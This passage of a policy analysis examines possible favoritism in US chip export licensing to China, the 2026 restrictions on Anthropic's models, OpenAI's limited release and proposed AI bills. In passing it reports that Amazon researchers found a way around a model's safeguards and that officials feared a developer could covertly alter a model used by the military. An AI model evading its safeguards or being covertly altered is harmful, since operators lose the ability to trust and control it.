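Nvidia also pledged $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project, the New York Times reported. Discussing the report in *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings*, newsletter writer Barber (2026) asks whether the pledge and Huang's access to the President changed how the government assessed the risks, and suggests comparing Nvidia's treatment with that of other companies seeking to sell advanced chips to China. That is the right comparison, but AMD is the only close match, and one comparison cannot separate the effect of a pledge from that of a better-known chip or a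 bigger legal department.

### The case for selling older chips

Huang's main argument to Trump and Lutnick was that selling less powerful chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology and makes it less likely to develop its own. He largely convinced them, according to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). Huang testified that Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States."

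The argument for allowing H200 sales is plausible. The H200 dates from 2023 and will not let Chinese developers match American companies that have much newer chips, and every H200 a Chinese company installs is a lost sale for a Chinese chipmaker. Critics answer that China can develop its AI and its chip industry at the same time. More computing power helps Chinese AI developers immediately, while the damage to Chinese chipmakers is slow and uncertain.

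Beijing complicated both sides' arguments by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H200. This suggests that it, too, believes the purchases would make China more dependent on American chips. But if Beijing will hold back imports whenever it thinks its own chipmakers need the business, selling older chips will do little to stop them from catching up.

Whichever side is right, persuading a president with an argument is not favoritism under the test used here. It may still be capture if officials heard the argument mostly from the company that would profit from it. The Wire China reported that the administration had gutted the National Security Council, which used to help drive export control policy, and had lost much of its technical expertise. That left fewer people to tell Trump why Huang might be wrong.

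### Reported pressure on BIS staff

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that, in the months before its publication, Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

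BIS's statement that decisions involve several agencies does not contradict this, because an agency can be consulted and then overruled. Overruling an agency can also be proper if the decision goes through the Operating Committee and the department can still appeal. The published reports do not show whether Kessler followed that procedure or told staff to skip it. The system worked roughly as designed if the departments put their objections in writing and chose not to appeal, but officials broke the rules if staff approved licenses before the departments could appeal.

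The records the House committee released probably cannot settle it either. They cover approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, whereas The Information wrote in November about "recent months." The pressure may have concerned later applications.

Kessler's motive is also unknown. An Under Secretary who pushes staff to approve licenses may be doing his job, which includes carrying out the President's announced policy when staff are reluctant. In an earlier Transport Topics report, unnamed sources said that he insisted on reviewing nearly every license. This makes it more likely that he was personally involved but doesn't explain why.

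### Delayed curbs and stopped inquiries

A company can also benefit when officials fail to impose or enforce a restriction. This works much like an exemption, but nobody has to apply for it and there may be no case file.

Caputo and Curi, reporting for Axios, interviewed six high-level sources who had heard or been briefed on discussions about companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China, including Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company. The sources said that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on November 5, 2026, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that the curbs would start a trade war with China. After Trump decided to go ahead, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back." A Commerce spokeswoman denied the report's claim that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent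 had confronted Lutnick, but did not immediately comment on the rest. On November 16, BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips in third countries.

Lutnick's reported warning about a trade war could be an innocent explanation for the delay, since the risk was real and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to care about trade. The sources were also his opponents in the argument, or people close to them, so they had a reason to make him look bad. They describe him repeatedly slowing down a presidential decision, which would have benefited Nvidia whatever his reasons.

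The allegations about enforcement are more serious. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports that Commerce investigators turned to the FBI because smuggling cases "died inside Commerce." Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes passages in which dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. According to a summary by Repocharts, a technology blog, one source described "50 or 60 investigations" that were cut back after meetings with Huang and Teter. Lutnick's spokesperson called the claims "completely false."

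Some inquiries may instead have stopped because nobody was left to pursue them. BIS lost many of its specialists in 2025, and the whole licensing system slowed down at the same time. Comparing the Nvidia cases with BIS's other investigations that year could help test this explanation, but nobody has published such a comparison. If inquiries into machine tools and aircraft parts continued while those into Nvidia chips stopped, a staff shortage would not explain the difference.

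There was still some enforcement. Peters told Congress in February that the government was increasing its efforts against chip smuggling, and the Justice Department brought the Super Micro case in March. The Justice Department's activity does not refute the claim about Commerce, because the investigators said they were sending cases to the FBI for that reason.

### What Huang told the Senate

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, two days after House lawmakers had questioned him for more than 11 hours behind closed doors. He acknowledged that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his prepared statement, he said Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China (CBS News,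 *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

That statement depends on the word "knowingly", and the senators' March letter had cited BIS guidance that a company cannot escape liability by avoiding bad information about its customers. Huang's admission that smuggling happens is also hard to reconcile with applications that all rated the risk of diversion as low. Both could be true if the smuggling ran through other countries and the direct sales to China went to well-known companies, but the two suspected fronts Mast identified weaken that explanation.

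Huang also said that Trump phoned him twice during his brief absence as chief executive in November, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. These calls are good evidence that the administration wanted Huang to run the company, but they came after most of the known approvals, and nobody has linked them to a particular license.

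Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors, and perhaps to regulators, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The chairman, Republican Tim Scott, told Nvidia to preserve all its documents on the matter. If Nvidia kept good records of its calls with officials, they may be more useful than the government's.

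### Applying the test for favoritism

On the public evidence, no license in this record meets the test for favoritism. The approvals followed a policy the President had announced, and they went to both companies that make such chips.

Most of the allegations are also not of favoritism in this sense. The Information's sources said that Kessler rushed approvals, and Axios's sources said that Lutnick delayed curbs, but neither group is reported to have said that Nvidia got these decisions in return for support. The CBS source who linked the stopped inquiries to meetings with Huang and Teter comes closest, but that account ties the decisions to access and does not mention the ballroom pledge.

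| Claim | Standing | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| BIS approved 879,868 of 3.4 million requested chips, 31 percent of them for four companies on the Pentagon's list | Established by license records | Already settled |
| Trump negotiated the H200 terms with Huang himself | Established by Huang's sworn testimony, without a White House account | Official notes of the talks |
| Kessler told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections | Alleged by two unnamed people | The departments' written recommendations and any appeals |
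| Lutnick and Kessler delayed curbs that Trump had approved | Alleged by unnamed officials; Commerce denies one detail | Dated records of each decision |
| Officials stopped smuggling inquiries after meetings with Nvidia | Alleged by unnamed insiders; Lutnick's spokesperson denies it | Case files, and what happened to inquiries into other products |
| Nvidia's ballroom pledge influenced a license | Unknown | A document or a witness |
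| BIS approved sales through New Matrix | Unknown | The license files |

The government already has nearly everything listed in the last column. Congress can demand the license files, and the November disclosure shows that at least one committee is willing to publish what it receives.

The Senate Banking Committee expects Lutnick to testify on December 17 and has authorized a subpoena in case he does not come voluntarily. He could say under oath why the inquiries stopped, if they did, and whether Nvidia's executives asked him to stop them. He is less likely to know what individual reviewers thought of a particular buyer. To learn that, the committee would need to question the BIS staff who handled the applications and the officials at the Defense, Energy and State Departments who reviewed them.

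## How governments decide on AI model exports, releases and waivers

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same export control law to AI models that it uses for chips, and officials soon had a say in which companies could use the newest American models first. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Chip licensing follows published steps, with deadlines and a role for several departments, but officials made most of the decisions about models by private letter or informal request.

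### The June 2 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The threshold therefore depends on those capabilities rather than on the computation used in training, and outsiders cannot know where it lies.

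The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organizations that get the model early. In the order, the 30 days come before release to these partners, although press accounts usually describe them as coming before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days.

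That part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that officials treated worse than its rival could not sue for breach of the order.

### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for something it could previously do without one. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and they often come before public rules. This one was far broader than usual, requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access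 to the models anywhere in the world.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over government records. The company could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did cite two legal authorities, a section of ECRA on emerging technologies and a regulation on sales that might help foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation applies to a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It is also doubtful that using a model over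 the internet counts as an export. BIS had told industry in three published opinions that remote access to cloud software does not, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mayer Brown's lawyers nevertheless think the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Officials can impose a restriction by letter with less scrutiny than they need to license a sale. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that nobody had carried out an interagency review of the Anthropic letter and that the rules did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The Commerce Department could therefore stop Anthropic's models on its own, but an ordinary license application also goes to the Defense, Energy and State Departments for review.

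A warning from another company prompted the letter. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny this. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

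Amazon's motives are hard to guess, because it has invested billions in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Amazon's information may well have been correct. But a steel importer facing an objection could read it online and file a rebuttal, while Anthropic had an hour and a half. Outsiders also cannot check the evaluation Kessler described, which he attributed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing unit. Administration officials told the unit to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report.

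### How the restrictions ended

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex. He wrote that safeguards were now appropriate and that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (letter quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

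Anthropic got its business back only after making commitments, which looks a little like rent extraction. But the reported commitments concerned safety standards and releases, which a regulator ought to ask about, and nobody has reported a payment or political favor. Because the terms were private, though, another developer could not know what it would have to promise to get the same treatment.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably removed much of the reason for the case. Anthropic objected publicly instead of suing. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute,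 and that this action did not meet that standard, according to Fortune (2026).

Some commentators suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the move. His remarks show hostility toward Anthropic in the cabinet, but Lutnick signed the letter, and nobody has produced evidence that he acted on Hegseth's behalf. The short duration also counts somewhat against the theory, because an official who wanted to hurt the company could have left its license applications undecided.

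### OpenAI's limited release

The government also intervened in a release by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at officials' request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

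OpenAI waited 12 days for general release, not much less than the 18 days that Anthropic's models were under license. But OpenAI was delaying a new product while customers kept using its older ones, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models that people already relied on.

A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That is consistent with the executive order, and OpenAI could in principle have refused the request. But the request came two weeks after Commerce had shown what it could do to a developer. In July, Kessler told lawmakers that developers who stay outside the order's process are now aware that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. His statement is the best evidence that the framework is less voluntary than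 its name suggests, because he is the official who would use those tools.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework at the end of July but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources who attended briefings, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Various administration officials conduct the review, so no single office is responsible for the outcome. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

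A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that selected companies had read a draft and sent back changes. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this favors the big firms that know the rules, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The disadvantage is probably modest for a developer that is exempt anyway. It would be more serious for a smaller company with a closed model that might cross the threshold, because it would have to plan a release around rules its competitors had helped edit.

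The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework and the names of the trusted partners. The administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that the government supplied on October 30. The government withheld all 60 pages it found, including the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI labs identifying partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

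The government says that disclosing the records could cause grave damage to national security, and that the partner lists come from confidential customer lists. Keeping the partners' names secret is defensible, since an organization with early access to a powerful hacking tool is an obvious target. The case for keeping the criteria secret seems weaker, because the executive order called for classifying only the process for testing models, and the government had already shown the framework to companies.

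Early access has commercial value. A cybersecurity firm that gets a new model weeks before its rivals can sell protection against flaws they cannot yet find. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The center is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but the libertarian Cato Institute makes a similar point, that secrecy leaves room to suspect cronyism whether officials clear a model or block it. The public evidence shows that the choice of partners creates an opportunity for favoritism, but not that favoritism has occurred. A congressional committee could quickly review the 28 messages for evidence of it.

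| Decision | Who decided | Written criteria | Published reasons | Means of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 order to Anthropic | Lutnick | None specific to models | None at the time; Kessler later cited the risks of spreading the models | License application, or a lawsuit over legal authority |
| June 26 exemption for named users of Mythos 5 | Lutnick | None public | None officially; the press obtained the letter | No known route for organizations left off the list |
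| Limits on GPT-5.6 and the July go-ahead | Unnamed officials; the White House denies giving approvals | None public | None from the government | None, because OpenAI formally agreed |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developers and officials together | Withheld | None | No enforceable rights under the order |

### Can discretion punish a critic?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept restrictions. In late February and early March 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

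A designation is the reverse of an exemption because it burdens one firm but not its competitors. One can test it for favoritism in the same way, by asking whether political opposition explains the decision after accounting for the stated criteria.

A government lawyer told the court that a supplier that objects to how the military uses its software might "manipulate the software" so that it does not work as the military expects, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. This concern about sabotage is legitimate, since a developer can change a model in ways that its users would struggle to detect. But every AI supplier has that ability. Anthropic stood out because it had stated its objections, so the evidence that it was a risk was also the speech that it said the government was punishing.

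In August Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record the government had submitted to justify its actions "slim". But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

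Because the designations rest on different laws, both rulings can stand at once. The ban on unrelated business is the hardest part to justify on security grounds, since a contractor that uses Claude to write marketing copy gives Anthropic no way to interfere with a weapon. The military also kept using Claude during the dispute, including to choose targets in Iran. It may have done so only because it had no replacement ready, in which case its dependence would make sabotage a more pressing concern.

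Lin's ruling is stronger evidence of political punishment than the tariff studies, which relied on statistical inference. Lin could read the government's own justification because the government had to produce a record and defend it. The June export order would be harder to test this way because courts have little power to review export control decisions.

### Waivers for AI developers

Lawmakers have also proposed letting officials waive rules for individual AI companies. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which he chairs. Under the bill as introduced, a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver from federal regulations that hinder its AI product. It would have to describe the risks and how it planned to limit them. The agency that wrote the regulation would have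 90 days to respond, and the White House office would treat a missed deadline as consent. The company could appeal a refusal to the same White House office. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in all.

The rule on an agency's silence resembles the one in export licensing, where a department that misses its deadline counts as having no objection. The appeal is more worrying, because an agency's refusal would have little force against a company with friends in the White House. Competitors that still had to follow the regulation would have no equivalent appeal against a waiver. Having to renew the waiver every two years would also give the company a reason to keep those friends.

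The regulatory sandboxes in the European Union's AI Act carry less risk of favoritism. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under the supervision of a national authority. The Act calls for transparent and fair selection criteria, a decision on each application within three months, and free access for small firms. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines for violations, but it remains liable for harm to others. The authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them. A firm could still benefit from a friendly regulator's advice, but sandboxes mostly offer guidance and protection from fines during a supervised test, so firms have less reason to lobby for them than for a ten-year waiver.

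### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would give the government explicit power over advanced models. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three.

Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to judge danger without them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

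Mandatory approval gives officials more power, because a developer cannot release anything until they act, and a delay of a few weeks could greatly benefit a rival. But it also produces a decision on every model, which an auditor can compare with the others. A regulator that can only block models may produce no record when it decides to leave a company alone. The reported delays in curbing the diversion of Nvidia's chips show how hard it is to investigate that kind of inaction.

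All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary signed the June letters. Commerce has the testing staff and export control experience, so this need not be a flaw. Much depends on whether the Secretary could overrule the regulator and whether a developer could challenge a refusal in court. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review of any restriction on a model, and perhaps to give itself the power to overturn one. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

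### China's draft controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). By contrast, the US Commerce Department treated use of Anthropic's models over the internet as an export in June.

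The American framework does not cover open models. China's draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, but requires a simplified licensing procedure for new open-source exports. A Chinese developer would therefore still need an official's permission to publish a restricted model, though presumably with less paperwork.

Publishing a model cannot be undone, so permission to publish is worth more than permission to make one sale, and officials cannot correct a mistake by declining to renew it. The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish before the final list takes effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until then, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which would at least warn the ministry of a rush. How much the ministry can favor well-connected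 developers under the simplified procedure will depend on what it may consider when refusing a developer.

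## Choosing between a fixed rule, a case-by-case decision, a price and a lottery

Designers of an exemption process must first decide how to allocate relief. Under a fixed rule, the government announces in advance who qualifies, and officials only check whether an applicant fits. In case-by-case review, officials weigh each application. A government can also sell permissions or allocate them by lottery. Systems usually mix these methods. BIS, for example, uses a performance limit to decide which chips it will consider for China and then reviews each sale, while customs officers collect a 25 percent charge.

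### Limits on chip performance

US chip controls rely mainly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It equals how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A laboratory can measure this, which leaves officials almost no room to favor anyone.

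Chipmakers respond to a fixed limit by designing products that fall just under it. The first controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had nearly the same processing power as its flagship H100 but slower connections. In October 2023 BIS stopped counting connection speed and tightened the limits on processing power. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, just under one of the new cutoffs, 2,400. But BIS had set no limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory, and the H20 had more of it than the H100. Memory bandwidth matters a great deal for running trained models, and in April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20.

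Chipmakers can legally design chips to fall just within a limit, and they need no political favor to do it. But each time they did, officials had to set new limits, which gave chipmakers something new to lobby about.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened case-by-case review for China in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X qualifies with a TPP of about 20,900, less than one percent under the limit. A TPP limit of 20,000 would have excluded it but still admitted Nvidia's H200. BIS named both chips as examples, and Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, call the rule "relatively narrowly tailored" to them.

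Chips qualify only if they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out in January 2026, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit the rules, as it did with the H20. But this also prevents a rival that had no suitable chip at the time from entering the market later.

The accompanying tariff fits the two products even more closely. According to Mayer Brown, it applies to chips in two narrow bands. The first covers the H200, with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The second covers the MI325X, with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The tariff would not apply to a chip with a TPP of 19,000.

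A limit set to allow particular products has much the same effect as exempting their makers. There may be nothing wrong with this one, since Trump had already announced that he would allow the H200 and BIS had to put that into technical terms. But BIS published no draft, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed 21,000 or which other figures officials considered.

### Thresholds for training and for data centers

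AI laws use similar thresholds for models, based on the number of operations used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses 10²⁶.

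Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers can also improve a system by having it reason for longer when it answers, which a limit on training largely misses. EU law partly deals with this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Both provisions make the rule more accurate but bring back discretion, which gives developers a decision to lobby about.

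Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the amount of computing is a poor guide to whether a system would work as a weapon. They note that Ukraine's military uses small models on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. They also think that regulators who measure computing come to depend on the few companies that own most of it, and that those companies gain influence over the rules. That is plausible, but a high threshold also puts the burden on those companies and spares small developers, so it would be a poor way for an incumbent to keep rivals out.

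Because the capability test in Trump's June 2026 order is classified, developers cannot easily aim just below its threshold. But outsiders also cannot tell whether officials apply the same threshold to everyone.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a threshold for data centers that BIS adopted in November 2026. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. To stop operators from splitting the work among several sites, BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to work as one. The law firm already suggests a way around the threshold, which is for operators with several sites to consider separating the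 computing they provide to such customers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the deals that followed

The most ambitious US attempt to allocate chips by fixed rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips freely, and adversaries such as China could buy almost none. Most countries were in the middle tier, where each could import about 50,000 advanced chips. That cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, though Caputo describes it as annual. Companies that met demanding security requirements could import more by getting trusted status under an expanded version of the validated end-user program.

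A foreign cloud company could therefore work out from the published text how many chips it could get and how to get more. Officials had used most of their discretion beforehand, when they assigned countries to tiers. They put Poland and Portugal in the middle tier, for example, and Germany and Spain in the top one. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, so even this rule left some room for bargaining.

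On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. US allies had also protested. The administration then turned to negotiation. On a visit to the Gulf that week, Trump announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Humain of Saudi Arabia and G42 of the UAE to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips.

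Unlike a rule writer, negotiators can demand security measures suited to one data center, ask for investment in the United States, and walk away if the buyer refuses. But such deals are harder to check for favoritism. If a country gets fewer chips than its neighbor, it cannot tell whether its security was weaker, it offered less investment, or it had fewer friends in Washington. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could at least have compared itself with the published criteria.

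The replacement might have turned the bargaining into a formal rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it two weeks later. 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the draft tied licensing to the amount of computing a buyer planned. Shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s would have had an easier path, and foreign companies would have had to make investments. An official told Reuters that the proposal never got past an early draft, which seems inconsistent with BIS submitting it as a final rule. A published investment requirement would at least have applied to everyone, though it would have favored rich buyers over careful ones.

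Gupta and Reddie blame the reversal on compute thresholds, arguing that officials had never specified what harm the limits would prevent, so nobody had to show that dropping them was safe. A simpler explanation is that a new administration wanted a different policy and could change course under ECRA without public comment. A clearer definition of the harm would probably not have saved the rule.

BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, 18 months after it stopped enforcing it. The same document required licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States. This gave American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals there. Every qualifying American company gets the exemption, so officials can't use it to reward one of them, but the industry as a whole would have had good reason to lobby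 for it.

### Turning repeated decisions into a rule

Case-by-case review works best when the cases are few, large and different from one another. BIS expected the January 2026 rule to bring only about 100 more license applications a year, and each could involve tens of thousands of chips. Officials can study 100 applications, but they could not study the steel exclusion requests in the same way, because tens of thousands arrived each year and many involved the same question about the same product.

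Commerce eventually used its past decisions to write a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariff Exclusions Process* (2020) created "general approved exclusions" for products that had drawn no objections from US producers. The first list covered 108 steel and 15 aluminum articles. Any importer could use them, in any quantity. The exclusions had no end date, although Commerce could change the list with a notice that took effect after 15 days, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Introduces General Approved Exclusions (GAEs) and Other Changes*.

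The change removed the official whom an importer might have persuaded, and it removed most of the rent because competitors shared the benefit. But it affected only a small part of the program. Commerce expected it to eliminate about 5,000 requests a year, less than a tenth of the total.

Commerce also chose some exclusions badly. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum Removed* reports that a later rule removed 30 of the 123 because the products had drawn objections or denials. A standing exemption also stops the flow of evidence that justified it, because importers stop applying and producers have no requests to oppose. Producers therefore need some way to object to the exemption itself.

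BIS could do the same with chip licenses. If it had approved 50 sales of similar servers to foreign hospitals, with no objection from any department, it could publish an exception for such sales. Reviewers would have more time for hard cases, and the hospitals' suppliers would no longer need a lawyer with contacts at BIS. The conditions would have to be tight, because smugglers would try to pose as hospitals.

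### Who keeps the rent when the government takes a share

The payments on chip sales to China, 15 percent in 2025 and 25 percent since January 2026, are the closest the United States has come to putting a price on export licenses. The chip in the earlier example costs $10,000 to make and would sell for $30,000 in China or $20,000 at home, so a license adds $10,000 to the seller's profit. If the seller bears the whole charge, 15 percent of the $30,000 price reduces this gain to $5,500, and 25 percent reduces it to $2,500. In Tullock's model, firms' spending on influence rises in proportion to the prize, so the 25 percent charge would cut that spending by three-quarters.

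The outcome depends heavily on demand at home, because the charge is a share of the chip's value, not of the extra profit from the license. If American customers would pay $25,000, the license adds only $5,000, which is less than the $7,500 charge, so the seller is better off not selling to China. If nobody at home wants the chip, the license adds $20,000 and the seller keeps $12,500 of it. The charge therefore leaves the most extra profit on aging chips, whose makers have the most to gain from lobbying. Sellers may also pass some of the charge on to buyers, although Nvidia has warned that it might be unable to pass on any of the 15 percent.

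Neither payment worked like a market price, because officials set the rate and still chose the buyers. The rate was also negotiable. Huang testified that Trump first demanded 50 percent. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, the difference between a 50 percent and a 25 percent rate on those sales was $600 million, or 60 times the $10 million Nvidia spent on lobbying.

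### Can a government that earns from approvals judge them fairly?

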